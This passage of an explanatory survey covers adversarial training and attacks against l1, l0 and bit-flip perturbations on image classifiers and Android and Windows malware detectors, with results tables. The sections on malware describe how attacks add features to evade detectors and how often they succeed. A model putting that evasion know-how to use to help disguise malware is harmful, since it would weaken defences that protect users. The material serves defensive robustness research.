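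One model kept 75.0% accuracy under ALMA and 59.3% under B&B, but only 20.2% under Square Attack, the gradient-free part of the ensemble, and 16.9% under the full ensemble. Other models also scored below their published figures. One that Maini and colleagues had reported at 54.0% l1 robust accuracy kept 46.8%.

### Collapse with ten attack steps

Under an l-infinity budget, catastrophic overfitting is mainly a problem of one-step training. Under an l1 budget it also occurs with multi-step attacks. Croce and Hein trained CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 12, with ten attack steps per image, and changed only the attack:

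| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy | Attacks behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, updating 1% of values | close to 0% | l1-APGD with 100 steps |
| SLIDE, updating 5% of values | about 50% | not stated |
| l1-APGD | 59.7% | EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and Pointwise combined |
| l1-APGD | 60.3% | l1-AutoAttack |

In the first run, the model initially resisted both the 10-step SLIDE attack used in training and the stronger l1-APGD. Around the 4,000th iteration, its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to almost zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. Updating 5% of the values prevented the collapse but weakened the training attack. The ten-point gap between this model and the one trained with l1-APGD is approximate, because the paper doesn't name the attack behind the 50% figure.

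The two figures for l1-APGD training come from the same network, a small ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 87.1%. The five rival attacks caused slightly more errors than l1-AutoAttack, although they were usually weaker. Croce and Hein suspect that the model overfitted a little to l1-APGD, which generated its training examples and also makes up half of l1-AutoAttack. Even by the lower figure, the model was 7.9 points more robust than the next best, which was trained on several norms at once.

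Researchers they cite also found l1 training difficult. Maini and colleagues reported that a model trained with l1 PGD was less than 8% robust at the same budget. Tramèr and Boneh had more success with SLIDE at a smaller budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8. Their l1-trained network kept 66.2% accuracy under a set of attacks that included SLIDE, EAD and the Pointwise Attack. They also saw overfitting when the fraction was fixed, so they varied it at random and used 20 steps instead of 10.

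These results suggest that the lack of variety in the training perturbations causes the collapse. An attack that always updates 31 values produces perturbations of similar sparsity, so the model can learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to other allowed perturbations. In training, l1-APGD also begins by updating 5% of the values, so the starting fraction can't explain its advantage over SLIDE at 5%. Croce and Hein present the lack of variety as a hypothesis. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) point out in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that Croce and Hein did not verify the sparsity of l1-APGD's perturbations with an independent measure.

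More recent evidence shows that the rest of the allowed set also contains strong attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with an l1 budget of 4, l1-APGD fooled the model on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. That cap forces an attack to change at least 64 values to use its full budget, compared with as few as 4 without it. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success.

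SLIDE depended more on large changes than l1-APGD did. Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap on change size that preserved at least 95% of each attack's success. On all six normally trained models, SLIDE's cap was two to four times looser than l1-APGD's. This fits the idea that SLIDE explores a narrower part of the allowed set. The researchers did not test training with either attack in these experiments, though, and adversarially trained models responded less uniformly to the caps.

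### Fast-EG-l1

Ten-step training takes a lot of compute, and the one-step methods developed for l-infinity budgets don't transfer well to l1. Jiang, Liu and colleagues proposed a one-step method for l1, Fast-EG-l1, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023). They trace the collapse of one-step l1 training to coordinate descent, their term for steps like SLIDE's that update only the values with the largest gradients. These steps produce very sparse perturbations, and a model that overfits to them becomes vulnerable to attacks that spread the change across more values.

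Fast-EG-l1 moves every value in proportion to its gradient and then projects the result onto an l1 ball:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the budget used in training and the step size $\alpha$ is $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. At a budget of 12, the step has an l2 length of about 3.46, the same as moving 12 values from 0 to 1. The projection still sets the smallest changes to zero, but how many remain nonzero depends on how the gradient is distributed in each image, so the method needs no fixed fraction.

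Jiang and colleagues train with twice the budget they use for testing. When they trained and tested at the same budget of 12, the model had 38.15% robust accuracy and 69.70% clean accuracy. Training at 24 raised these to 50.27% and 76.14%, but training at 36 lowered them to 48.10% and 70.05%. Weaker training attacks usually reduce clean accuracy less, so it is odd that training at 12 gave lower clean accuracy than training at 24.

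Their comparison on CIFAR-10, again with a test budget of 12, includes two one-step methods from research on l-infinity training:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 36.29% | 0.76 hours |
| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 hours |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 hours |
| Auto-PGD (several steps) | 55.77% | 2.58 hours |

Fast-EG-l1 took about a quarter as long as Auto-PGD training but ended 5.5 points less robust. It did not collapse and needed no extra memory. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 46.74% at a budget of 72. The next best one-step method reached 45.82% and took about a third longer.

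The collapse seems to have a different cause under l1. GradAlign prevents it under l-infinity budgets, but under l1 it doubled the training time for almost no gain over FGSM with a random start. The remedies that work for each norm are still similar. Fast-EG-l1 and Mehouachi and Jabari's version of FGSM both make the size of each change depend on the gradient, whereas FGSM changes too many values and SLIDE-like steps change too few.

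The difference between fast and slow training is hard to separate from the effects of other choices. Multi-step training reached 55.77% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but 60.3% in Croce and Hein's, a gap almost as large as the one between Fast-EG-l1 and Auto-PGD. Multi-step attacks are also still used in recent work, such as Yan and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which use 10-step APGD by default and include joint training on l-infinity and l1 attacks. Jin and colleagues still test l1 robustness with a budget of 12.

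## How can a model be trained against changes to a few pixels?

An l0 attack has to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them, and choosing the pixels is harder. If the attack used in training keeps picking poor locations, the model learns to resist changes there and remains vulnerable to changes elsewhere.

### Why ordinary PGD gets stuck

PGD0, which Croce and Hein published in 2019, is the most direct way to adapt PGD to an l0 budget. After each gradient step, it keeps the largest changes, up to the allowed number of pixels, and resets the rest to zero.

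Suppose the attack may change one pixel of a greyscale image and has already raised pixel A by 0.6. Pixel B now has a gradient three times as large as A's, so the next step adds 0.1 to A and 0.3 to B. A's total change is now 0.7 and B's is only 0.3, so the attack keeps A's change and resets B's to zero. This repeats at every later step, so the attack never switches to B. A much larger step would allow the switch, but the attack would then be choosing its pixels from the gradient at a single point.

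Because the l0 set isn't convex, the attack can't move gradually from changing some pixels to changing others, since the perturbations in between would change both and could exceed the pixel budget. Zhong and Liu found that PGD0 is very likely to end at a poor local maximum for this reason. Some other attacks, such as SparseFool and GreedyFool, produce sparse perturbations without enforcing a fixed budget, and they become much weaker when their perturbations are cut down to fit one.

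### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD, the attack that Zhong and Liu developed, separates the size of the changes from their location. It writes the perturbation as

$$\delta = p \odot m$$

Here $p$ holds a proposed change for every colour value of every pixel, $m$ is a mask with a 1 for each selected pixel and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. The only limit on $p$ is that the changed colour values must stay in their valid range. This limit applies to each value separately, as an l-infinity budget does, so Sparse-PGD can update $p$ with the same sign-of-the-gradient step as l-infinity PGD.

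The mask can't change gradually, because its entries are either 0 or 1. Sparse-PGD instead gives each pixel a continuous score, $\tilde m$, and selects the pixels with the highest scores. The gradient for the scores is

$$g_{\tilde m} = \nabla_\delta L \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m)$$

added up over a pixel's three colour values. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\sigma'$ is its slope. The product of $\nabla_\delta L$ and $p$ estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied the proposed change. Unselected pixels have proposed changes too, so their scores can build up over many steps until they displace selected ones. In the example above, B could eventually overtake A. The formula is an approximation, because it ignores the step that picks the highest scores.

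On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, the attack starts from random proposed changes and random scores, then repeats these steps:

1. Select the 20 pixels with the highest scores and apply their proposed changes.
2. Stop if the model misclassifies the image.
3. Move the proposed changes by 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the image within its valid range.
4. Update the scores with a step of fixed length along their gradient.
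5. If the selection has stayed the same for three iterations, replace all the scores with new random ones.

The random restart in step 5 is needed because small changes to the scores usually leave their ranking, and so the selection, unchanged.

Step 3 can use either of two gradients. The "sparse" gradient, $\nabla_\delta L \odot m$, is zero outside the mask, so it updates only the 20 selected pixels. The "unprojected" gradient, $\nabla_\delta L \odot \sigma(\tilde m)$, replaces the mask with the sigmoid of the scores, which is never zero, so it updates all 1,024 pixels. This also improves the changes proposed for pixels that the attack may select later. Neither gradient gives the stronger attack on every model.

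Zhong and Liu added the components one at a time and attacked a CIFAR-10 model from Jiang and colleagues' l1 training. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Attack at 20 pixels | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate proposed changes and mask | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores for the mask | 33.9% |
| With random restarts | 18.1% |

Separating the changes from the mask, without the other modifications, weakened the attack. The scores and the restarts made it stronger, and both help it change which pixels it selects.

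### What changes in training

Adversarial training runs the attack on every batch, so Zhong and Liu limited it to 20 iterations, compared with up to 10,000 in testing. They used this shorter attack in both plain adversarial training and TRADES. Their version of TRADES uses cross-entropy loss to find perturbations and applies the TRADES penalty only when updating the model.

Three other changes mattered a great deal. The first is to pick either the sparse gradient or the unprojected one at random for each batch, because running the attack with both would double its computation. The TRADES model trained this way reached 61.7% robust accuracy, compared with 41.5% when training always used the sparse gradient and 39.4% when it always used the unprojected one. Switching between them every five epochs gave 51.5%.

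The attack also has to restart less often, because with only 20 iterations, frequent restarts leave too little time to refine a selection of pixels. Restarting after 10 unchanged iterations instead of 3 raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%.

Finally, the training attack gets a larger budget than the test attack. All the models below faced a test budget of 20 pixels:

| Pixels the attack may change in training | Robust accuracy |
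|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% |
| 40 | 39.7% |
| 80 | 54.5% |
| 120 | 61.7% |
| 160 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 55.5% |

The best training budget is six times the test budget and covers almost 12% of the image. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) suggest this is because a weak attack is more likely to include the important pixels when it can change more pixels overall. They compared the pixels that training attacks changed with those that a much stronger 20-pixel attack changed, and found more overlap when the training budget was larger.

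### Results under Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu built Sparse-AutoAttack, an l0 counterpart of AutoAttack, to test these models. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then Sparse-PGD with the sparse gradient, then a random search called Sparse-RS. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations. Sparse-AutoAttack leaves out AutoAttack's adaptive step sizes and special loss because they did not make the l0 attacks stronger.

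Zhong and Liu trained four small networks (PreActResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 against l0 attacks and tested them at 20 pixels. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result of whichever gradient version was stronger:

| Training | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
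| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

The models trained with PGD0 resist PGD0 but few other attacks. Testing them only with PGD0 would have put their robust accuracy at 56% or 61%, when it was actually below 5%. Sparse-PGD training produced much more robustness. Its larger training budget explains only part of the difference, since the TRADES version still had 34.0% robust accuracy when trained with a budget of 20 pixels.

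Training with Sparse-PGD also worked on larger images. ImageNet-100 images have 50,176 pixels, and Zhong and Liu allowed the attacker to change 200 of them. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, a model trained with Sparse-PGD was 61.2% accurate, while one trained with PGD0 was 1.8% accurate. On a set of German traffic sign images, where the attacker could change 600 pixels, the accuracies were 85.4% and 0.0%. Both tests used 500 images.

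On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 models trained with Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS alone found nearly all the errors that Sparse-AutoAttack found. On the traffic-sign model, it was barely stronger than Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS starts with a set of changed pixels and repeatedly swaps some for others at random, keeping the swaps that strengthen the attack. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. Although it uses only the model's outputs, it reduced the CIFAR-10 TRADES model's accuracy to 61.8%, about 20 points lower than Sparse-PGD did with full access to the gradients.

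Zhong and Liu attribute this gap to gradient masking, which they found to be common among sparse attacks. After each gradient step, the attack projects the perturbation back onto the set of allowed perturbations. This set isn't convex, so the perturbation often moves in a very different direction from the gradient. A gradient also describes only small changes around the current point, but an l0 attacker can turn a black pixel white in one move, and random search can try that whole move and measure the result.

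Sparse-RS is too slow to use in training. It weakens sharply with fewer than 100 iterations, and training with 20 iterations gave almost no robustness. Its results were still improving after 10,000 iterations, so a longer search would probably lower the 61.7% figure.

### Why one-step training collapses

Training with 20-step Sparse-PGD and TRADES took 5.5 hours on one GPU for a small CIFAR-10 network. Zhong and colleagues tried to shorten this by using a single attack step. Robust accuracy fell from 61.7% to 31.0% with TRADES, and from 36.2% to 0.0% without it.

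The collapse to zero is catastrophic overfitting. Under an l-infinity budget, a shorter attack step can help to prevent it, so Zhong and colleagues checked whether the size of the changes was also to blame here. They took the one-step perturbations for a collapsed model and scaled them down:

| Share of the full perturbation applied | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 77.5% |
| 0.2 | 69.1% |
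| 0.4 | 80.4% |
| 0.6 | 88.0% |
| 1 | 90.4% |

Scaling the one-step attack's perturbations never brought accuracy below 69%, while Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0%. The two attacks also changed almost entirely different pixels. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack fails because it picks poor locations. This explains why GradAlign, which prevents the collapse under l-infinity budgets, left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

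The model was more accurate on fully perturbed images than on clean ones. This may be because the attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the model can learn to recognize the label from the changed pixels.

### A rougher loss surface

During one-step l0 training, clean accuracy swung widely, even late in training when the updates to the model were small. Zhong and colleagues attribute this instability to the shape of the training loss. A small change to the model's parameters may move the worst perturbation to a completely different set of pixels, which can abruptly change the gradient used to update the model.

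Such jumps can be much larger under an l0 budget. Two perturbations that each change 120 pixels, with none in common, can be up to 720 apart in l1 distance, compared with at most 193 for two perturbations within an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

Zhong and colleagues also measured the roughness directly by estimating the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. These eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change. They were higher for l0 training than for l1, l2 or l-infinity training, even when the l0 attacker could change only one pixel.

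In a second test, they computed the gradient for the model update twice, once on one-step perturbations and once on perturbations from a long attack. The average distance between the two gradients was 15.8 with an l0 budget of one pixel, but only 0.0009 for l1 and 0.0007 for l-infinity. One-step training is therefore a reasonable substitute for multi-step training under l1 and l-infinity, but a poor one under l0. Some of the gap between l0 and the others may be a result of collapse, however, because the l0 model came from the one-step method that collapses, while the other models came from methods that don't.

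Extra attack steps don't prevent the collapse by themselves. The 20-step method normally ends each attack as soon as the model misclassifies the image. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule and trained against attacks that could change up to 40 pixels, the model collapsed even with 20 steps, and the gradients during training became much larger.

### Smoothing the loss

Their remedy, Fast-LS-l0, combines two ways of smoothing the loss. One is to use soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes instead of putting it all on one. The other is to add the loss on the clean image to the loss on the perturbed one:

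$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The clean image stays the same when the worst perturbation jumps, so giving the clean image some of the weight in the loss makes the gradient jump less. Zhong and colleagues proved that soft labels limit how fast the loss can change, and that the combined loss limits how abruptly its gradient can change.

TRADES provides both kinds of smoothing, since it includes a clean loss and uses the prediction on the clean image as a soft label for the perturbed one. Fast-LS-l0 adds self-adaptive training, which from halfway through the run gradually replaces each label with a running average of the model's own predictions. It also changes some random pixels before the attack starts. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 20 pixels, always with one attack step:

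| Training loss | No additions | With self-adaptive labels | With self-adaptive labels and random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed images only | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Clean and perturbed images, $\alpha = 0.75$ | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |

Soft labels account for most of the improvement, and the combined loss achieves little without them. The soft labels that worked all came from the model's own predictions. Ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a fixed amount of probability evenly over the classes, left robust accuracy at 0.0%. The proof covers any soft label, so it can't fully explain the improvement.

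The one-step method Fast-LS-l0 reached 63.0% in 50 minutes, while 20-step TRADES training reached 61.7% in 5.5 hours. When Zhong and colleagues gave the 20-step method the same additions, it reached 65.5%, so using a single step lowers the result by about 2.5 points. On ImageNet-100, the one-step method reached 72.4% at 200 pixels in 44 hours, compared with 75.8% in 359 hours for 20-step TRADES.

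Smoothing also seems to reduce gradient masking. On the original 20-step TRADES model, the random search lowered accuracy about 20 points more than Sparse-PGD did. The gap was 6 points for the 20-step model with the additions and less than 2 points for the Fast-LS-l0 model.

The result also depends on the architecture. With the same method, a small ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network with about as many parameters as a ResNet-18) reached 78.6% at 20 pixels, while a Swin Transformer of similar size reached 58.9%.

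### Newer attacks for testing

Sparse-PGD looks for an error within a fixed budget. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, search instead for the smallest number of changes that causes an error. Their attack replaces the l0 count with a smooth approximation:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, close to a full count of 1, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. Because the sum is smooth, gradient descent can reduce it. The attack first lowers the model's confidence in the correct class until it makes an error, then reduces the number of changes. Reducing the sum tends to leave many tiny changes, so after each step the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the model is wrong and lowers it otherwise.

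Cinà and colleagues compared the σ-zero attack with Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and PGD0 under fixed limits on the number of changes, and σ-zero was the strongest in 17 of 18 settings. With a limit of 24 changes, σ-zero reduced one robust CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 22.9%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 27.5% and Sparse-PGD to 33.6%.

These tests count colour values, however, so changing all three values of one pixel counts as three changes. The ranking is different when the limit is on the number of pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that σ-zero and PGD0 leave 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 images correctly classified as Sparse-AutoAttack does, and rates Sparse-PGD as the strongest white-box attack for a fixed number of pixels. Part of the gap between Sparse-AutoAttack and the other two is expected, because Sparse-AutoAttack combines three attacks and σ-zero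 is designed to reduce the number of changed values, not to cause an error within a given number of pixels.

If an attack finds the smallest perturbation for each image, robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need more changes than the budget allows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this to draw a full curve of robust accuracy against budget. It combines several attacks and divides a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the model) among them. In its largest l0 ensemble, σ-zero receives 8,500 of the 12,000 queries.

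They then score each model by the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an ideal model. The ideal model is as robust on each image as the most robust tested model for that image. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, Zhong and Liu's TRADES model had the highest l0 score, at 72.2. Their plain Sparse-PGD model scored 56.8 and came fourth, also behind two models trained against attacks in other norms.

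These two models were also the hardest to test. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble fell further short of the whole attack pool's best result on them than on any other model. The plain model's score was 60.3 with 4,000 queries and fell to 56.8 with 12,000. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, which Scionis and colleagues acknowledge don't faithfully test models with masked gradients. Sparse-RS found many errors on both models that Sparse-PGD missed, so the models' l0 scores may still be too high. The framework can accept black-box attacks, and adding a random search would be the obvious way to check.

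## What changes when inputs are binary and the attacker flips bits?

An attack on a photograph has to choose which values to change and how far to move them. When every input value is 0 or 1, the only possible change is a flip, so the attack only has to choose where. Malware detectors are the best-studied case. Many of them describe a program as a long list of features, with a 1 for each feature the program has and a 0 for each it lacks. A feature might be a request to use the camera or a call to a particular Windows function. (Researchers also speak of bit flips when an attacker corrupts a model's stored weights, but the flips here are all in the inputs.)

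### Norms on binary data

If the original and altered inputs contain only 0s and 1s, each entry of the perturbation $\delta$ is −1, 0 or 1. Both $|\delta_i|$ and $\delta_i^2$ are then 1 for a flipped value and 0 for any other, which gives

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \|\delta\|_1 = \|\delta\|_2^2 = \text{number of flips}$$

The number of flipped bits is called the Hamming distance. Nine flips have an l0 and l1 size of 9 and an l2 size of 3, so using these sizes as budgets defines the same threat model in all three measures.

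The l-infinity size of a change to binary inputs is 1 whether the attacker flips one value or all of them. An l-infinity budget below 1 therefore allows no flips, and a budget of 1 allows every possible input. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, called the l-infinity norm "inappropriate" for this reason. They limited the l1 size to 20 instead, so their attack could change at most 20 features of an Android app. The same arithmetic applies to binary event-camera data, covered in the next section.

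### How rounding can erase an attack

PGD needs inputs that can change gradually. To use it on binary data, researchers let each value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, attack this relaxed input, and then round the result to 0 or 1.

Suppose an input is (0, 0, 1, 1), and PGD moves every value by 0.3 towards the other end of its range. The relaxed input is (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7), and the model may well misclassify it. But rounding at 0.5 returns the original input, so the attack has no effect. If PGD moves every value by 0.6 instead, rounding gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which flips all four values. On an input with thousands of features, the larger step could flip thousands of them.

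In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) describe both problems for black-and-white images, such as scanned cheques. An l1 budget doesn't solve the first problem. An attack that allows fractional pixel values can divide a budget of 3 into ten changes of 0.3, and rounding the pixels back to 0 or 1 then erases all ten.

### Why malware attacks add features

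*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts the min-max objective to Windows programs. Its detector uses 22,761 features, one for each Windows function found in its collection of programs.

In this threat model, the attacker may turn any number of 0s into 1s but never a 1 into a 0. Removing a function call could break the malware, but adding one usually doesn't change what the program does. A program with features (1, 0, 0) can therefore become (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1). A program that lacks $r$ features has $2^r$ allowed versions, including the original.

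Grosse and colleagues set a stricter limit, allowing their attack only to add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists the app's components and permissions. They chose this limit because each addition takes one line and doesn't interfere with the code.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues altered only the malware during training, because developers have no reason to make a harmless program look malicious.

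### Four training attacks

They compared four ways of solving the inner maximization, each with 50 steps:

- Deterministic rounding runs PGD on the relaxed input with steps of 0.02, long enough for a value to travel from 0 to 1. It then sets every value above a fixed threshold to 1 and restores any feature that the program originally had.
- Randomised rounding runs the same PGD but draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature. A value of 0.3 then becomes 1 with a probability of 30%, so small relaxed changes no longer always disappear.
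- Bit gradient ascent works on the binary input directly. At each step, it adds every feature whose gradient is at least $\|g\|_2/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of features. This threshold is the root-mean-square size of the gradient's entries.
- Bit coordinate ascent changes at most one feature per step, the one with the largest gradient in the direction of the flip.

The two rounding methods keep the altered program only if its loss is higher than the original's. The two bit methods keep the version with the highest loss among those they visited.

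If a program lacks four features with gradients of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, bit gradient ascent has a threshold of about 0.296 and adds the first two, while bit coordinate ascent adds only the first. PGD raises the first three equally because it uses only the sign of each gradient. If those signs never change, all three reach 1 and both kinds of rounding add them. The random thresholds matter only for values that end between 0 and 1, for example because their gradients changed sign during the attack.

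The published formula for bit coordinate ascent can select a feature that the program already has, if removing it would raise the loss most. The rule against removals then restores the feature, so the program doesn't change and every later step makes the same choice.

All four methods use a gradient to predict the effect of a flip, but a gradient describes only small changes. Balkanski and colleagues avoid this problem by trying each possible flip and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. Their attack could often make Tesseract, a text-recognition program, read a different English word by changing only one pixel. But trying thousands of flips at every step would make adversarial training very slow.

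### Which attacks the trained models resisted

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained the same network with each method and tested it on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 harmless programs. They also included a version of the attack from Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time to raise the model's score for "harmless". The table gives clean accuracy, then the evasion rate under each attack. The evasion rate is the share of all test malware that the model labels harmless, including malware it misses even without an attack.

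| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Deterministic rounding | Randomised rounding | Bit gradient | Bit coordinate | Harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 92.0% | 6.4% | 21.1% | 7.3% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomised rounding | 91.3% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| Bit gradient | 92.1% | 39.6% | 17.8% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 68.4% |
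| Bit coordinate | 91.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.8% | 7.9% | 98.6% |
| Harmless score | 90.8% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 14.1% | 15.6% |

Every model resisted the attack it was trained on, but only the model trained with randomised rounding also had good protection against the other three attacks. Even that model missed 35.0% of the malware under the harmless-score attack, compared with 5.7% without an attack.

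Variety in the training examples probably explains much of the difference. Training with randomised rounding covered about 4 times as many distinct malware inputs as ordinary training. Training with bit coordinate ascent covered no more than ordinary training, which is consistent with that attack often getting stuck.

Randomised rounding lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points, but this figure combines two larger changes that partly offset each other. The share of harmless programs wrongly flagged rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, while the share of malware missed fell from 8.1% to 5.7%. The model had become more likely to classify any program as malicious. Most programs in practice are harmless, so even a small rise in the false positive rate can produce many false alarms.

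### A stronger attack for testing

The tests from 2018 used fairly short attacks. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, built a stronger one, σ-binary, from the σ-zero attack described in the previous section. It uses the same smooth approximation to the number of changes, and runs for up to 10,000 iterations:

1. It changes the relaxed input to make the detector answer "harmless" with as few changed features as possible.
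2. It ranks the features by the size of their relaxed changes and flips them one at a time, largest first, until the detector answers "harmless".
3. When progress stalls, it adjusts how confident the wrong answer has to be, so that the search explores the area around the decision boundary.

The second step, which they call prioritised binary rounding, has no fixed threshold at 0.5, so a relaxed change of 0.3 can still cause a flip if it ranks high enough. To test the effect, they applied this rounding and two older kinds to the output of an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner, which tends to make many small changes. Against an undefended network, the attack succeeded every time with prioritised rounding but only 49.45% of the time with the better of the two older kinds.

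Jafari and Shameli-Sendi used σ-binary to test eight Android malware detectors, trained on apps drawn from a collection of 23,196. The detectors use 10,000 features from Drebin, a common scheme that records properties of an app such as its permissions, function calls and network addresses. Five of the detectors add a second model that checks for signs of tampering, and they treat any app it flags as malicious. The attacker knows about this second model and must fool it too.

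| Defence | Clean accuracy | False positives | Attack success, at most 10 flips | At most 50 flips | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.38% | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Tampering detector only (four designs) | 93.73–97.18% | 4.28–10.63% | 91.20–97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| Training with randomised rounding | 96.24% | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| Training with a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 94.86% | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
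| Mixture of attacks and tampering detector (PAD-SMA) | 94.43% | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

The tampering detectors gave almost no protection by themselves. The median successful attack on each of those four designs needed 4 flips, the same as on the undefended network. ICNN, one of the four, also had lower clean accuracy than any of the three adversarially trained models.

Adversarial training raised the median to 10 flips with randomised rounding and 30 with AT-MaxMA. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 3.0 points and at least doubled the false positive rate. None of the models stayed robust when the number of flips was unlimited. This suggests that the low evasion rates from 2018 depended heavily on the attacks used in the test, but it doesn't contradict them, because the programs and features are different.

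The choice of attack mattered just as much for AT-MaxMA. An l1 version of PGD with no limit on flips succeeded in only 32.76% of cases, while σ-binary succeeded in 96.62%. PAD-SMA had previously kept at least 83.45% accuracy against 15 gradient-based attacks with no limit on their changes, but σ-binary succeeded against it in 94.56% of cases when the attacker knew about the tampering detector. When the attacker didn't know, σ-binary succeeded in only 3.32% of cases.

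### The cost depends on the classifier

Most of this evidence comes from neural networks, but many malware detectors are simpler models. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) compared more than 1,000 Android detectors that they trained using deep neural networks, decision trees and linear support vector machines (SVMs), which add up a weight for each feature. They used two sets of binary features, 10,000 from Drebin and a compact set of 379 called RAMDA.

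Their main experiments limited the training attack to between 5 and 100 flips. The table shows clean F1 scores for some of the models. The F1 score combines the share of malware the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. It is more informative than accuracy here because only about 10% of the apps are malware.

| Classifier and features | Flips allowed in training | Ordinary training | Training with PGD | Training with a realistic attack |
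|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin | 50 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.1% |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 90 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| Decision tree, Drebin | 70 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 75 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 77.5% |
| Linear SVM, Drebin | 100 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 85.1% |
| Linear SVM, RAMDA | 25 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 70.9% |

PGD training hardly affected the neural networks but lowered the linear SVM's score by 13.5 and 19.5 points. A linear model has only one weight per feature, so it can't adjust its decisions for altered malware without also changing them for many ordinary apps. The realistic attack, PK-Greedy, makes only changes an attacker could make to a working app. Training against it lowered the SVM's score far less, perhaps because PGD also produces combinations of features that no real app would have.

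A stronger training attack did not reliably produce a more robust model. Bostani and colleagues compared PGD with JSMA, an attack whose examples the model misclassifies with less confidence. Half of the 240 models trained with JSMA were more robust than their PGD counterparts. Raising the training budget to several hundred flips brought little or no benefit and sometimes reduced robustness.

Some results were also erratic. A decision tree trained with PGD had a robust accuracy of 58.1% with a budget of 50 flips, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. The team fixed the random seeds instead of averaging over repeated runs, so small differences between individual models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

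### DeepTrust

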